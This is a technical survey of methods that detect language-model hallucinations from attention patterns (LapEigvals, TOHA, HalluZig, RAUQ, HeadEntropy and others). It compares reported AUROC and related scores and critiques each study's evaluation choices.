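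Two simpler sets of features went through the same kind of classifier. One consists of the largest eigenvalues of the attention matrix itself, which are just the weights that tokens give themselves. The other has one number per head, the log-determinant, which comes from the training-free method LLM-Check and is the sum of the logarithms of those same self-weights. Both would be identical for patterns 1 and 2. The comparison therefore shows whether it helps to include the attention that tokens receive from others. These are AUROC scores, averaged over the three models:

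| Dataset | Log-determinant | Largest self-weights | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions in a conversation about a passage) | 0.738 | 0.759 | 0.821 |
| HaluEval | 0.815 | 0.822 | 0.846 |
| NQOpen | 0.766 | 0.761 | 0.782 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.750 | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.832 | 0.864 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.788 | 0.786 | 0.798 |

Using received attention improves error prediction, but usually only slightly. LapEigvals scores highest in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, and its lead over the log-determinant averages 0.03 overall but 0.08 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, even the 5 largest Laplacian eigenvalues per head predict errors better than the 100 largest self-weights.

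The group tried five values of k and reported the best result. The paper describes only a training and a test portion, so the group probably chose k using the test scores, which would make the results slightly too high. The log-determinant has no setting like k, so choosing k this way could explain part of the small lead over it.

The paper's preliminary evidence is weaker than it looks. For each head, the group tested whether its features differ significantly between correct and hallucinated answers. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was significant for 91% of heads using Laplacian eigenvalues and 80% using the log-determinant. But the group counted each answer's ten largest eigenvalues as separate examples, and a larger sample can make even a small difference significant.

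As in van Dijk's tests, the signal is spread through the network. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.1, the best single layer scored 0.780 and all layers together scored 0.872. The result is also fairly stable across prompts, with four wordings of the instructions giving scores between 0.882 and 0.895 at a temperature of 1.

The features cover the question as well as the answer, so they may partly measure how hard the question is. The main prompt also contains five worked examples, and most answers are a few words long, so the answer is a small part of each graph.

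### The shortest links from answer to prompt

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) presents TOHA, a method for detecting contextual hallucination by examining how an answer connects to its prompt. TOHA uses ideas from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies features of shape such as connected pieces and loops.

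TOHA turns each attention weight into a distance, 1 − weight, so tokens with strong attention between them are close together. It sets all distances within the prompt to zero, then finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. This set is called a minimum spanning forest. Its total length is the divergence, which TOHA divides by the number of answer tokens.

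Suppose a document states that a bridge opened in 1932, and the model answers "in 1932". In this invented example, the highest attention weight from "in" to any prompt token is 0.4, and the weight from "1932" to the same year in the document is 0.9. The distances are 0.6 and 0.1, so the divergence is 0.7, or 0.35 per token. If the model instead writes "in 1923", the weight from "1923" might be only 0.3 to the document's year and 0.5 to the preceding "in". Its shortest link is then the one to "in", with a distance of 0.5, and the divergence rises to 1.1, or 0.55 per token.

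Computing the divergence for every head is slow, so the group selects a few heads using about 100 labelled answers. For each head, they subtract the average divergence of supported answers from that of hallucinated ones, and rank the heads by the difference. They then average the divergences of the top heads, up to ten, choosing the number that works best on the same labelled answers. They call TOHA training-free because it fits no classifier, though it needs labels.

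The same few heads separated the two kinds of answer on several datasets. Many of them are among the model's 25 strongest copying heads, which fits the task because an answer supported by a document often repeats the document's words. Averaging just the four strongest copying heads requires no labelled hallucinations. On CoQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.89 with Llama-2-7B, against 0.90 for the full method, and 0.77 with Mistral-7B, against 0.89.

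In the selected heads, hallucinated tokens often attend strongly to the start marker, as induction heads do when there is nothing to copy. This is a little puzzling because, if the marker counts as part of the prompt, a token that puts nearly all its weight there has a short link and a low divergence. TOHA presumably works because heads concentrate their weight even more on a word they are copying.

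| Model | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum | MS MARCO | CNN/Daily Mail and recent news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.65 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 | not tested | not tested |

AUROC is high on CoQA and SQuAD and modest elsewhere, perhaps because of how the group built the datasets. For CoQA and SQuAD, the group labelled an answer as supported only if it matched the reference exactly by ROUGE-L. A hallucinated answer had to score 0.3 or less, contain none of the reference answers and be confirmed as a hallucination by GPT-4o. The group excluded the many answers in between, such as a correct answer in a longer sentence, though a detector in real use would have to judge them too. The exact matches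 are also likely to be short phrases copied from the passage, which should be especially easy to detect using copying heads.

The other datasets had no such filter. GPT-4o alone labeled the XSum answers, and human annotators labeled those for MS MARCO and the news summaries. Bazarova and colleagues suggest that hallucinations are harder to detect in long answers because only a small share of the tokens are hallucinated. Averaging over the whole answer would then dilute the signal.

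### Following loops through the layers

Both methods treat each head's graph separately. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) instead follows one graph as it changes from layer to layer.

One method averages all the heads in a layer, keeps only the strongest edges (a fixed percentage of the total), and identifies loops among them. For example, if "sat" has strong edges to "The" and "cat", and "cat" has one to "The", the three edges form a loop. The usual topological tools can track a graph only as it gains edges, but an edge that is strong in one layer may be weak in the next. The method therefore uses zigzag persistence, which handles both additions and removals. It starts with the first layer's graph, adds the second layer's edges, removes those that only the first layer had, and continues this way to the last layer, recording when each loop appears and disappears.

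Samaga and colleagues turn these lifetimes into features in three ways. A persistence image is a blurred map of when loops appear and disappear, a Betti curve counts the loops present at each stage, and persistence entropy is a single number that measures how evenly the lifetimes are distributed. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, uses these features to predict whether the text contains a hallucination.

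The group proposes that true statements produce loops that last for many layers, while hallucinations produce many short-lived ones. The paper illustrates this with the loop lifetimes from three texts of each kind. A successful classifier doesn't confirm the idea, because it could be using any difference in the features.

One such difference is length. In any graph, the number of independent loops equals the number of edges, minus the number of nodes, plus the number of separate pieces. HalluZig keeps a fixed share of the edges, so their number grows roughly with the square of the text's length, and the number of loops grows with it. In one test set, the RAGTruth summaries, a summary counts as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported passage, and a longer summary has more chances to contain one. A classifier given only the length would show how much length matters, but the main comparisons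 don't include one.

HalluZig can also detect how much the strong links change between layers. When two neighbouring layers share few edges, combining them produces more edges and therefore more loops. The full method improved F1 by 12.78% over a version that analyzed each layer separately. This supports following the graph across layers, though counting the edges that two layers share might capture much of the same information.

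The next table compares the persistence image, the best of the three kinds of feature, with LLM-Check's attention score. FAVA contains Wikipedia-style passages in which people marked the errors.

| Test texts | Model supplying the attention | LLM-Check AUROC | HalluZig AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA | Llama-2-7B | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| FAVA | Llama-3-8B | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| FAVA | Vicuna-7B | 0.72 | 0.83 |
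| RAGTruth summaries | Llama-2-7B | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| RAGTruth summaries | Llama-2-13B | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| RAGTruth summaries | Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The comparison favours HalluZig, which learns from labelled examples, while LLM-Check is a fixed formula. The HalluZig scores also come from the best of several runs with different random seeds.

A comparison with LapEigvals, which also learns from labels, is less one-sided. On NQOpen, HalluZig scored 0.730 to LapEigvals's 0.748 with Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.712 to 0.693 with Llama-3.2-3B. On TruthfulQA, HalluZig scored higher with both models, 0.733 to 0.589 and 0.641 to 0.539. But Binkowski and colleagues had reported 0.829 and 0.787 for LapEigvals on TruthfulQA. Samaga and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their labels, which put 711 answers in one class and only 91 in the other. Having so few examples of one class makes the TruthfulQA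 scores unreliable for both methods.

In this comparison, six of the twelve scores that Samaga and colleagues give for LapEigvals and other earlier methods match those published by Binkowski and colleagues to three decimal places. So many matches would be unlikely if Samaga and colleagues had run these methods themselves on answers generated at a different temperature, as they report. If some scores do come from the earlier paper, the methods were not all tested on the same answers. The lead on NQOpen with Llama-3.2-3B depends on one of the matching scores.

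Averaging the heads lets a classifier transfer between models, because the features don't refer to particular heads. A classifier trained on Vicuna-7B and tested on Llama-3-8B still beat LLM-Check by 3%, and one trained on Llama-3-8B and tested on Vicuna-7B beat it by 7%. The group acknowledges, however, that averaging can hide an unusual head.

Features from only the first 70% of the layers gave over 98% of the F1 score obtained with all layers. Long texts remain a problem because finding the loops takes a lot of computation.

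### Letting a network learn the features

In all these methods, a person decides which property of the graph to measure. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) proposes a method called CHARM that instead learns what to measure from labelled examples.

CHARM is a graph neural network that stores a vector for each token and updates the vectors in rounds. In each round, it combines each token's vector with messages from the tokens linked to it, using parameters learned in training. After two rounds, a token's vector can reflect tokens two links away. CHARM averages or adds up the vectors to make a prediction about the whole answer, or makes a prediction for each token to find which part is wrong.

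The paper argues that such a network can include hand-designed detectors as special cases. For instance, adding up the attention that a token receives takes one round of messages. But training may not find a good formula even if the network can represent it. Ostmeier and colleagues gained nothing from replacing logistic regression with a small neural network. A graph network has access to more structure than theirs did, but it can also fit more chance patterns in the data.

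### Simpler statistics on the same answers

Bazarova and colleagues compared their divergence with simpler features. For each kind of feature, they trained an L1-penalized logistic-style classifier on the values from all heads and measured its AUROC.

| Feature | Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | Mistral-7B, CoQA | Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | Llama-2-7B, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
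| Attention to the first token | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Standard topological features | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| TOHA's divergence | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The divergence performs much better, but topology as such doesn't seem to be the reason, since the standard topological features do worse than entropy with Mistral. Unlike those features, the divergence measures only how the answer attaches to the prompt. Leaving the distances within the prompt unchanged lowered TOHA's AUROC on CoQA from about 0.90 to 0.75 for one model and 0.60 for the other, and on MS MARCO both models scored below 0.4.

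The entropy scores are surprisingly low. A trained classifier that scores 0.38 does worse than guessing, which suggests that it learned chance patterns in its training examples. The CoQA data for Llama-2-7B contains only 750 answers, while Ostmeier and colleagues found that HeadEntropy's performance leveled off at around 10,000 examples. The result is therefore good evidence that the divergence works better than entropy with little data, but weaker evidence that it would still work better with plenty.

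The group also tested the lookback ratio with TOHA's head-selection procedure. On CoQA, the ratio scored 0.76 with Llama-2-7B and 0.71 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 for the divergence. On XSum, it scored 0.59 and 0.58, compared with 0.68 and 0.69.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces SinkProbe, which uses a simpler feature called sink scores. These measure how strongly tokens act as attention sinks. The paper compares sink scores with lookback ratios, TOHA's divergence and Laplacian eigenvalues by using each as input to the same logistic regression. Sink scores had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The models had 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the datasets covered question answering and mathematical reasoning. The divergence and the lookback ratio may be at a disadvantage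 in mathematics, where there is usually no document for the answer to draw on.

The paper describes the three older features as conceptually related to sink scores. The LapEigvals formula shows the connection, since a token that collects attention from many later tokens has a high average weight received. The first token is an important exception. It can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1 and its eigenvalue cannot be above zero. LapEigvals keeps the largest eigenvalues, so it can miss the first token, which is the strongest sink in most heads.

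If each answer token keeps only its strongest link to an earlier token, those links connect the whole answer to the prompt, so TOHA's divergence cannot exceed their total length. In the bridge example, the two are equal. Averaging each answer token's largest weight on an earlier token would therefore be a natural baseline that needs no spanning forest, but neither comparison by Bazarova and colleagues includes it.

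## Tests without labels and on unfamiliar tasks

Most of the classifiers described so far were trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset. In real use, a detector will also receive questions unlike its training examples, and its performance can drop sharply. When Ostmeier and colleagues tested HeadEntropy's classifier on unfamiliar datasets, its average AUROC fell from 0.87 to about 0.74. A plain average over all the attention heads, with no training, did equally well.

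### Why a classifier can fail on a new dataset

A classifier learns whatever patterns separate right answers from wrong ones in its training examples, including patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Suppose a trivia dataset asks about capital cities, which the language model usually gets right, and about little-known footballers, which it usually gets wrong. A head that links first names to surnames will focus sharply when the question is about a footballer, so the classifier may learn that sharp focus in this head predicts a wrong answer. On medical questions, the same head might focus sharply on the names of familiar drugs, and the classifier would rate correct answers as likely to be wrong.

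Researchers can detect this problem with an out-of-domain test, in which they fit the classifier to one dataset and test it on another. Testing on more questions from the same trivia dataset would miss the problem, because the connection still holds there.

Researchers can also replace the classifier with a training-free score, a fixed formula with no fitted coefficients. The formula can't learn a dataset's peculiarities, but someone has to decide in advance whether a high value predicts a correct or an incorrect answer. A score with an AUROC of 0.27 separates the two as well as one with 0.73 if it is reversed, but researchers would need labelled answers to know to reverse it.

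HeadEntropy's training-free version averages the trace, its measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, over the answer's tokens and then over all heads. A lower average means the answer is more likely to be correct. The group chose this direction without labels, based on its argument that training narrows attention on well-learned material. The average weights every head equally, including idle heads and any in which wide attention suggests a correct answer.

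### LLM-Check and the choice of layer

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, use the weight that each token gives itself. Their attention score for a layer is

attention score = Σₕ (1/m) Σⱼ log weightₕ(j, j)

where j runs over all m tokens of the prompt and the response, and h runs over the layer's heads. Self-weights of 0.2 and 0.05 have logarithms of −1.6 and −3.0, so a head with only these two tokens would contribute −2.3.

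A higher score means a hallucination is more likely. In the group's example, a true text about a dinosaur documentary names the Discovery Channel, and a false version names the National Geographic Channel. The logarithms for the channel's name averaged −6.60 in the true text and −5.83 in the false one, so the false name's tokens had higher self-weights. The group argues that false information in a text should change a model's internal activity. This is a reason to expect some difference, but it doesn't explain why self-weights should rise rather than fall.

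The formula has no coefficients, but the user has to choose a layer, and Sriramanan and colleagues found that performance can vary widely between layers. On FAVA, the set of passages with marked errors, they report results from layer 21 for Llama-2-7B, layer 19 for Vicuna-7B and layer 23 for Llama-3-8B. When they divide the errors by type, they report results from layer 20 or 21 for four types and layer 5 for unverifiable statements. This variation suggests that they picked the layers with the best results, which requires labelled examples. A user without labels would have to guess, and would probably get lower scores than the published 0.68 to 0.72.

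Still, the score did much better than two classifiers that the group trained on hidden states from FAVA. The classifiers reached only 0.56 and 0.57 on about 100 test passages. The dataset is small, so a fixed formula has an advantage over a classifier with thousands of features, which has little data to learn from.

### RAUQ and the preceding token

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) found that attention weights in particular heads can indicate an error. They asked Llama-3.1-8B what King Henry is holding in the *Portrait of Henry VIII*. The right answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model's answer included a falcon. One head had put fairly high weight on the preceding token for most of the answer, and this weight dropped sharply at "falcon". Averaging all the heads in a layer largely hid the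 difference between correct and incorrect answers.

Their method, RAUQ, therefore selects one head in each layer, the one that puts the most weight on the preceding token on average over the answer. This takes no labels. RAUQ then computes a confidence value for each token in turn:

confidenceᵢ = α × pᵢ + (1 − α) × aᵢ × confidenceᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to token i, aᵢ is the selected head's weight on the preceding token, and α sets the balance between them. The first token's confidence is its probability.

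Suppose α is 0.2, the first token has a probability of 0.9, and the second has 0.8. If the head puts a weight of 0.6 on the first token, the second token's confidence is 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.59. If the weight drops to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.23, although the model's probabilities haven't changed. Each token's confidence also depends on the previous token's confidence, so low confidence in one token carries over to the next.

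The uncertainty of a layer is the average of −log(confidence) over the answer. RAUQ uses the highest value among the layers in the middle third of the model. (The head in the falcon example is in layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B, outside the range of layers 10 to 22 that RAUQ uses.)

Vazhentsev and colleagues changed LLM-Check's attention score step by step to see which parts of the method matter. They report the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system discards the most uncertain ones. A PRR of 0 is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over twelve datasets for Llama-3.1-8B.

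| Score | PRR |
|---|---|
| Attention score | 0.069 |
| Attention score, generated tokens only | 0.101 |
| Attention score, generated tokens and selected heads | 0.144 |
| RAUQ | 0.413 |

Ignoring the prompt and selecting heads both help, but by far the largest gain comes from the last step, which adds the token probabilities and carries confidence forward. RAUQ therefore combines attention with output probabilities, and removing attention from the formula often made the results substantially worse. Attention probably contributes less in instruction-tuned models, the kind people chat with, because α is 0.9 and the attention term gets a weight of only 0.1. For these models, RAUQ also replaces the probability with a measure based on token entropy.

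The two groups also disagree about what a high attention score means. Sriramanan and colleagues treat it as a sign of hallucination, while Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the score as a measure of confidence. In the second group's tests, the score had a positive PRR on nine of the twelve datasets but −0.295 on medical questions and −0.142 on science questions. Reversing the score would help on those two datasets but hurt on most of the others.

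RAUQ does slightly worse than trained detectors on the datasets used to train them, but Vazhentsev and colleagues report that on average it does much better on other datasets. Computing it adds 0.3% to the running time. Most of the errors to which RAUQ assigns high confidence are common misconceptions, which a model may have seen many times in training.

### Five datasets without training

Ostmeier and colleagues compared training-free scores on the three datasets from their main experiments and two others, FEVER (claim checking) and MATH (competition mathematics). The table gives AUROC, averaged over five models. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The lookback column uses the average lookback ratio as the score, without a classifier.

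| Dataset | HeadEntropy mean | Attention score | Token entropy | Lookback mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.693 | 0.659 | 0.609 | 0.719 |
| HotpotQA | 0.668 | 0.616 | 0.657 | 0.596 |
| MedMCQA | 0.806 | 0.721 | 0.684 | 0.596 |
| FEVER | 0.632 | 0.549 | 0.578 | 0.645 |
| MATH | 0.879 | 0.882 | 0.700 | 0.376 |
| Average | 0.736 | 0.685 | 0.646 | 0.586 |

The HeadEntropy mean has the highest average score. It comes first on only two datasets but is never far behind the best. The lookback mean is best on TriviaQA and FEVER, but on MATH more attention to the prompt evidently goes with errors rather than correct answers.

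The two highest scores on MATH and the high scores of Qwen and Gemma on MedMCQA may partly reflect responses cut off at the 768-token limit. Mathematical reasoning is often long, so responses could frequently be cut off. A simple check for a final answer would catch the same responses.

### The results depend heavily on the model

Averaging over datasets instead shows much larger differences. The ICR column is a plain average of the ICR scores.

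| Model | HeadEntropy mean | Attention score | Token entropy | ICR mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.580 | 0.271 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.743 | 0.628 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.691 | 0.576 | 0.465 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.706 | 0.773 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.501 | 0.723 | 0.522 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the HeadEntropy mean is barely better than guessing, while token entropy reaches 0.723. On Qwen3-32B, the HeadEntropy mean reaches 0.800 and token entropy only 0.576. The HeadEntropy mean has the better overall average, so choosing a score by that average would give the worse one for Llama.

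Three of the five models are from the Qwen3 family, which therefore dominates the overall average. If each family counted equally, the HeadEntropy mean would average 0.69 and token entropy 0.67, and most of HeadEntropy's lead would disappear.

Llama's result is especially surprising because HeadEntropy's trained classifier works well for this model on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Wide attention may accompany errors in some of Llama's heads and correct answers in others, so that averaging cancels the signal. Part of the classifier's score may also come from peculiarities of each dataset.

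The group notes that the HeadEntropy mean works best on models that write out their reasoning, and leaves open why the result is weak on Llama, which answers directly. Reasoning may make the difference between known and unknown material easier to see in the attention patterns, but it also makes cut-off responses more likely. Qwen3 models can answer without written reasoning, so repeating the test in that mode would help separate the effect of reasoning from that of the model family.

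The ICR mean shows that a fixed direction can be unreliable. Reversing it on Qwen3-1.7B would raise the score from 0.271 to 0.729, close to its 0.773 on Gemma, but the same reversal would lower the Gemma score to 0.227. The average of the hidden states has the same problem, scoring 0.346 on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.750 on Qwen3-8B, even though both models are from the same family.

### Moving the classifiers to other datasets

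Trained classifiers can give each head its own direction, but they may learn directions that hold on only one dataset. These are the average AUROC scores that Ostmeier and colleagues report for classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar datasets:

| Features | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy (HeadEntropy) | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Hidden states | 0.87 | 0.62 |
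| ICR scores | 0.77 | 0.49 |

Attention entropy loses only about half as much as hidden states when the data changes. The ICR classifier drops to the level of guessing.

On unfamiliar datasets, the average scores of HeadEntropy's trained classifier and its training-free mean differ by only 0.001, so the coefficients that raise AUROC to 0.87 on familiar data bring no average benefit. The group concludes that, away from the training data, the classifier adds little to the general rule that narrower attention goes with correct answers. That is plausible, but nearly equal averages don't prove it, because the classifier could, for example, be better than the mean on Llama and worse on Qwen3. Comparing the two methods on each model would show whether they succeed on the same answers.

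The paper is inconsistent about this comparison. According to the abstract, the untrained mean matches a hidden-state classifier transferred to another dataset, which scores 0.739. In the main results, the mean instead matches the transferred HeadEntropy classifier, and an appendix lists only 0.62 for hidden states. The main results also report that hidden states lose 0.299 when transferred, which would take them from 0.868 to 0.569, not 0.739. The abstract probably names the wrong classifier, and 0.62 is the more credible figure for hidden states.

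The AUROC of hidden states falls from 0.739 to 0.62 on new data, which gives the attention features a clear advantage there, at least on average over these models. If it had stayed at 0.739, the attention features would have no advantage.

### From parliamentary speeches to phone calls

Speech models offer a harder test of transfer, because both the kind of recording and the task can change. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) looked for hallucinations in two models that turn recordings into text, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. A hallucination here is fluent text with no basis in the recording.

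When a model transcribes speech correctly, some heads move steadily through the audio as the text advances, so their attention patterns show a diagonal line. In one Voxtral head, this line broke up during a hallucination, and attention fell back to the beginning of the recording. The researchers computed four features per head to capture such changes:

- the share of attention that goes to the audio, as opposed to the text written so far;
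- the similarity between the head's attention to the audio at one step and at the next, which rises when the head stops moving;
- the entropy of the attention within the audio;
- the entropy of the attention within the text input.

They fitted logistic regressions to 40,000 VoxPopuli recordings of European Parliament speeches in four languages. An automatic rule labelled the outputs by combining the number of wrong words with the change in meaning. Human judges agreed with 98% of the rule's hallucination labels, but the rule found only 44% of the hallucinations they identified. The classifiers therefore learned mostly from severe hallucinations, with many milder ones labelled as correct.

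The out-of-domain test used CALLHOME, a set of phone conversations with noise, interruptions and people talking over one another. Scores are PR-AUC, a measure suited to rare errors because it depends on how many of the flagged outputs are real hallucinations. A random score gets roughly the share of hallucinations in the data, so the last row gives the baseline for each column. These are the results for Voxtral:

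| Detector | VoxPopuli | CALLHOME |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,840 features | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 300 features (75 heads for each of the four measures) | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 99 stable features | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Token entropy, no training | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.16 |

To find the 99 stable features, the researchers fitted an L1-penalized classifier five times on different parts of the training data and kept the features it used in at least four of the fits. The smaller set scores 0.03 lower on parliamentary speeches and 0.09 higher on phone calls. This fits the idea that many of the discarded features reflected quirks of the training data.

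The same approach did not help on Qwen-2-Audio, where using 300 features instead of all of them lowered the CALLHOME score from 0.61 to 0.59. Perplexity, which needs no training, scored 0.69. The evidence that using fewer features helps therefore comes from one model and one change of dataset.

Qwen-2-Audio's classifiers also flagged far too many of the CALLHOME phone call transcripts, between 67% and 79%, when only about 21% were hallucinations. Waldendorf and colleagues attribute this mainly to a threshold that no longer fits, because the PR-AUC scores were similar on both datasets. But the random baseline is about 0.03 on VoxPopuli and 0.21 on CALLHOME, so similar scores mean a smaller improvement over guessing on CALLHOME. The classifiers may therefore also be worse at distinguishing hallucinations there.

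Changing the task reduced performance much more. Classifiers trained on transcription had a PR-AUC on speech translation of 0.15 for Qwen-2-Audio and 0.08 for Voxtral, against a random baseline of 0.05. Classifiers trained on translation scored 0.44 for both models, so attention does contain information about translation errors, but the coefficients learned from transcription mostly don't capture it. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because the translation test counted the 5% of outputs with the lowest scores on an automatic quality measure as hallucinations.

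Removing the classifier did not solve the problem here. LLM-Check's attention score was near or below the random baseline on both transcription datasets for Qwen-2-Audio, and no better than random on the CALLHOME phone calls for Voxtral. RAUQ did much better, scoring 0.61 for Qwen-2-Audio and 0.52 for Voxtral on CALLHOME, but token entropy alone reached 0.67 and 0.59.

### Do different tasks depend on the same heads?

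A shared signal could be a general tendency across the whole network, such as narrower attention on correct answers. The HeadEntropy mean supports this for Qwen3 and Gemma. Its direction is the same for trivia, medicine, claims and mathematics, so it is hard to explain as a quirk of one dataset. The Llama result shows that not all language models have this tendency.

The same few heads could also carry the signal in every task, but the evidence conflicts. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that the heads RAUQ selects largely overlap between tasks, and that choosing them with labelled data gives similar results. But RAUQ selects heads by how much weight they put on the preceding token, and a head that usually attends to that token will probably do so in any task. The overlap shows that these heads attend similarly across tasks, which is weaker evidence of a shared signal than if a selection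 based on errors had found the same heads.

Waldendorf and colleagues selected heads by how useful they were for predicting errors. For each measure, they compared the 50 most important heads for transcription with the 50 most important for translation, and found that 8% to 32% were the same. Two random sets of 50 heads from about 1,000 would share roughly 5%, so the overlap is larger than chance for most measures, but still small. It was largest for the similarity between steps, which directly measures whether a head's attention has stopped moving through the audio.

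A small overlap doesn't prove that different heads matter in each task. Waldendorf and colleagues mention that if two heads carry nearly the same information, a classifier may rely on one for transcription and the other for translation almost by accident. One test would be to fit a classifier for translation using only the heads selected for transcription. If it worked nearly as well as one with all the heads, the two tasks would share useful heads, and only the coefficients would need to change.

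## Comparisons with output probabilities and hidden states

A language model computes hidden states and next-token probabilities whenever it runs, and a classifier can use either without the attention patterns. Attention features are only worth extracting if they predict correctness better than these signals or improve predictions when combined with them. On familiar data, HeadEntropy and a hidden-state classifier had nearly the same average AUROC. Training one classifier on both signals and testing it on the same answers would show whether the two methods detect the same errors or different ones.

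### Attention dispersion and output entropy

*Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (More and Pawar, 2026) tests whether attention predicts wrong answers to mathematics problems better than output probabilities do. It uses Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

For each generated token, More and Pawar compute the Shannon entropy of every head's attention and average the entropies within each layer. The dispersion is the standard deviation of these averages across layers. If three layers have average entropies of 1, 2 and 3, the dispersion is 0.82, and if all three average 2, it is 0. More and Pawar call this measure temporal, but it compares layers at a single token.

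One logistic regression was trained on three output features: the average and highest token entropy, and a probability for the whole answer. A second was trained on four attention features: the average and highest attention entropy, a measure of attention confidence, and the average dispersion.

| Problems | Model | AUROC, output features | AUROC, attention features | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
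| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.5B | 0.690 | 0.699 | 0.009 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 1.5B | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| MATH-500 | 3B | 0.582 | 0.658 | 0.076 |

More and Pawar repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times and applied a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the positive differences outweigh the negative ones. All three gains were significant, with p-values from 0.0017 down to 0.00000006. But the test assumes independent differences, and every repeat reuses the same answers, so ten repeats don't provide ten times as much evidence. The sample for the 3B model has 254 answers. An AUROC near 0.6 on a sample that size has a margin of error of about ±0.07, so the largest gain is much less certain than its p-value suggests.

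The gain also can't be attributed specifically to dispersion, because the classifier used three other attention features. On MATH-500 with the 3B model, average and maximum attention entropy both had considerable weight but in opposite directions, with a high maximum predicting a wrong answer. Combining the output and attention features worked best there, which suggests that both contribute.

### Attention entropy and token entropy

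In work on Qwen3 models, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found only a weak relationship between attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention, and token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token (*Not All Tokens Learn Alike*). Over 97,995 generated tokens, the correlation was −0.19, so either measure accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. Attention tended to be slightly narrower when the model was less certain. Because the two measures overlap so little, attention entropy may add information that token entropy doesn't provide.

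A model's output probabilities may not reflect how widely its attention is spread. A step in a calculation may be hard to get right even though it depends on just two earlier numbers, and the word "therefore" may be easy to predict even though the model draws on a whole paragraph.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers and gets rewards for correct ones. They used only a fifth of the tokens in each answer. When they used the tokens with the highest attention entropy, five of eight runs collapsed, and the average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 22.1. Training on the tokens with the highest token entropy gave an average of 34.4, the same as training on all tokens.

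However, the group averaged the attention weights of all the heads in a layer before computing the entropy. If one head puts all its weight on "cat" and another puts all its weight on "sat", each has an entropy of 0, but their average is split equally between the two words and has an entropy of 0.69. The weak correlation may therefore not hold for HeadEntropy, which treats heads separately. Even if it holds, it shows only that attention entropy could add information to token entropy, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with token entropy.

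### Adding attention to the other signals

Volodichev and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, read a document, a question and another model's finished answer. One run provides all the features:

- nine numbers from the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into next-token probabilities;
- 64 numbers that summarize the hidden states of one middle layer;
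- seven attention statistics from induction heads, such as the largest weight and the entropy;
- 64 numbers that summarize, for every head in every layer, how much attention goes to the tokens that attract the most (the sink values).

The group fitted logistic regressions to different combinations of features and tested them on all 12 pairings of three datasets with four model sizes. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are unsupported with the share of unsupported answers that the detector flags.

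Adding attention features significantly improved F1 in 6 of the 12 pairs and never significantly lowered it. The benefit depended on which other signals the classifier already had.

| Attention features | Added to | Pairs with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seven statistics | Logits | 4 (RAGTruth questions, all model sizes) |
| Seven statistics | Hidden states | 2 (RAGTruth questions, 0.6B and 8B) |
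| Seven statistics | Logits and hidden states | 0 |
| Sink values | Hidden states | 2 (HaluBench, 4B and 8B) |

The seven statistics therefore have no demonstrated benefit for a detector that already uses both logits and hidden states. The researchers didn't test adding the sink values to such a detector. The test sets contain only 150 to 546 groups of related examples, which may be too few to detect modest gains.

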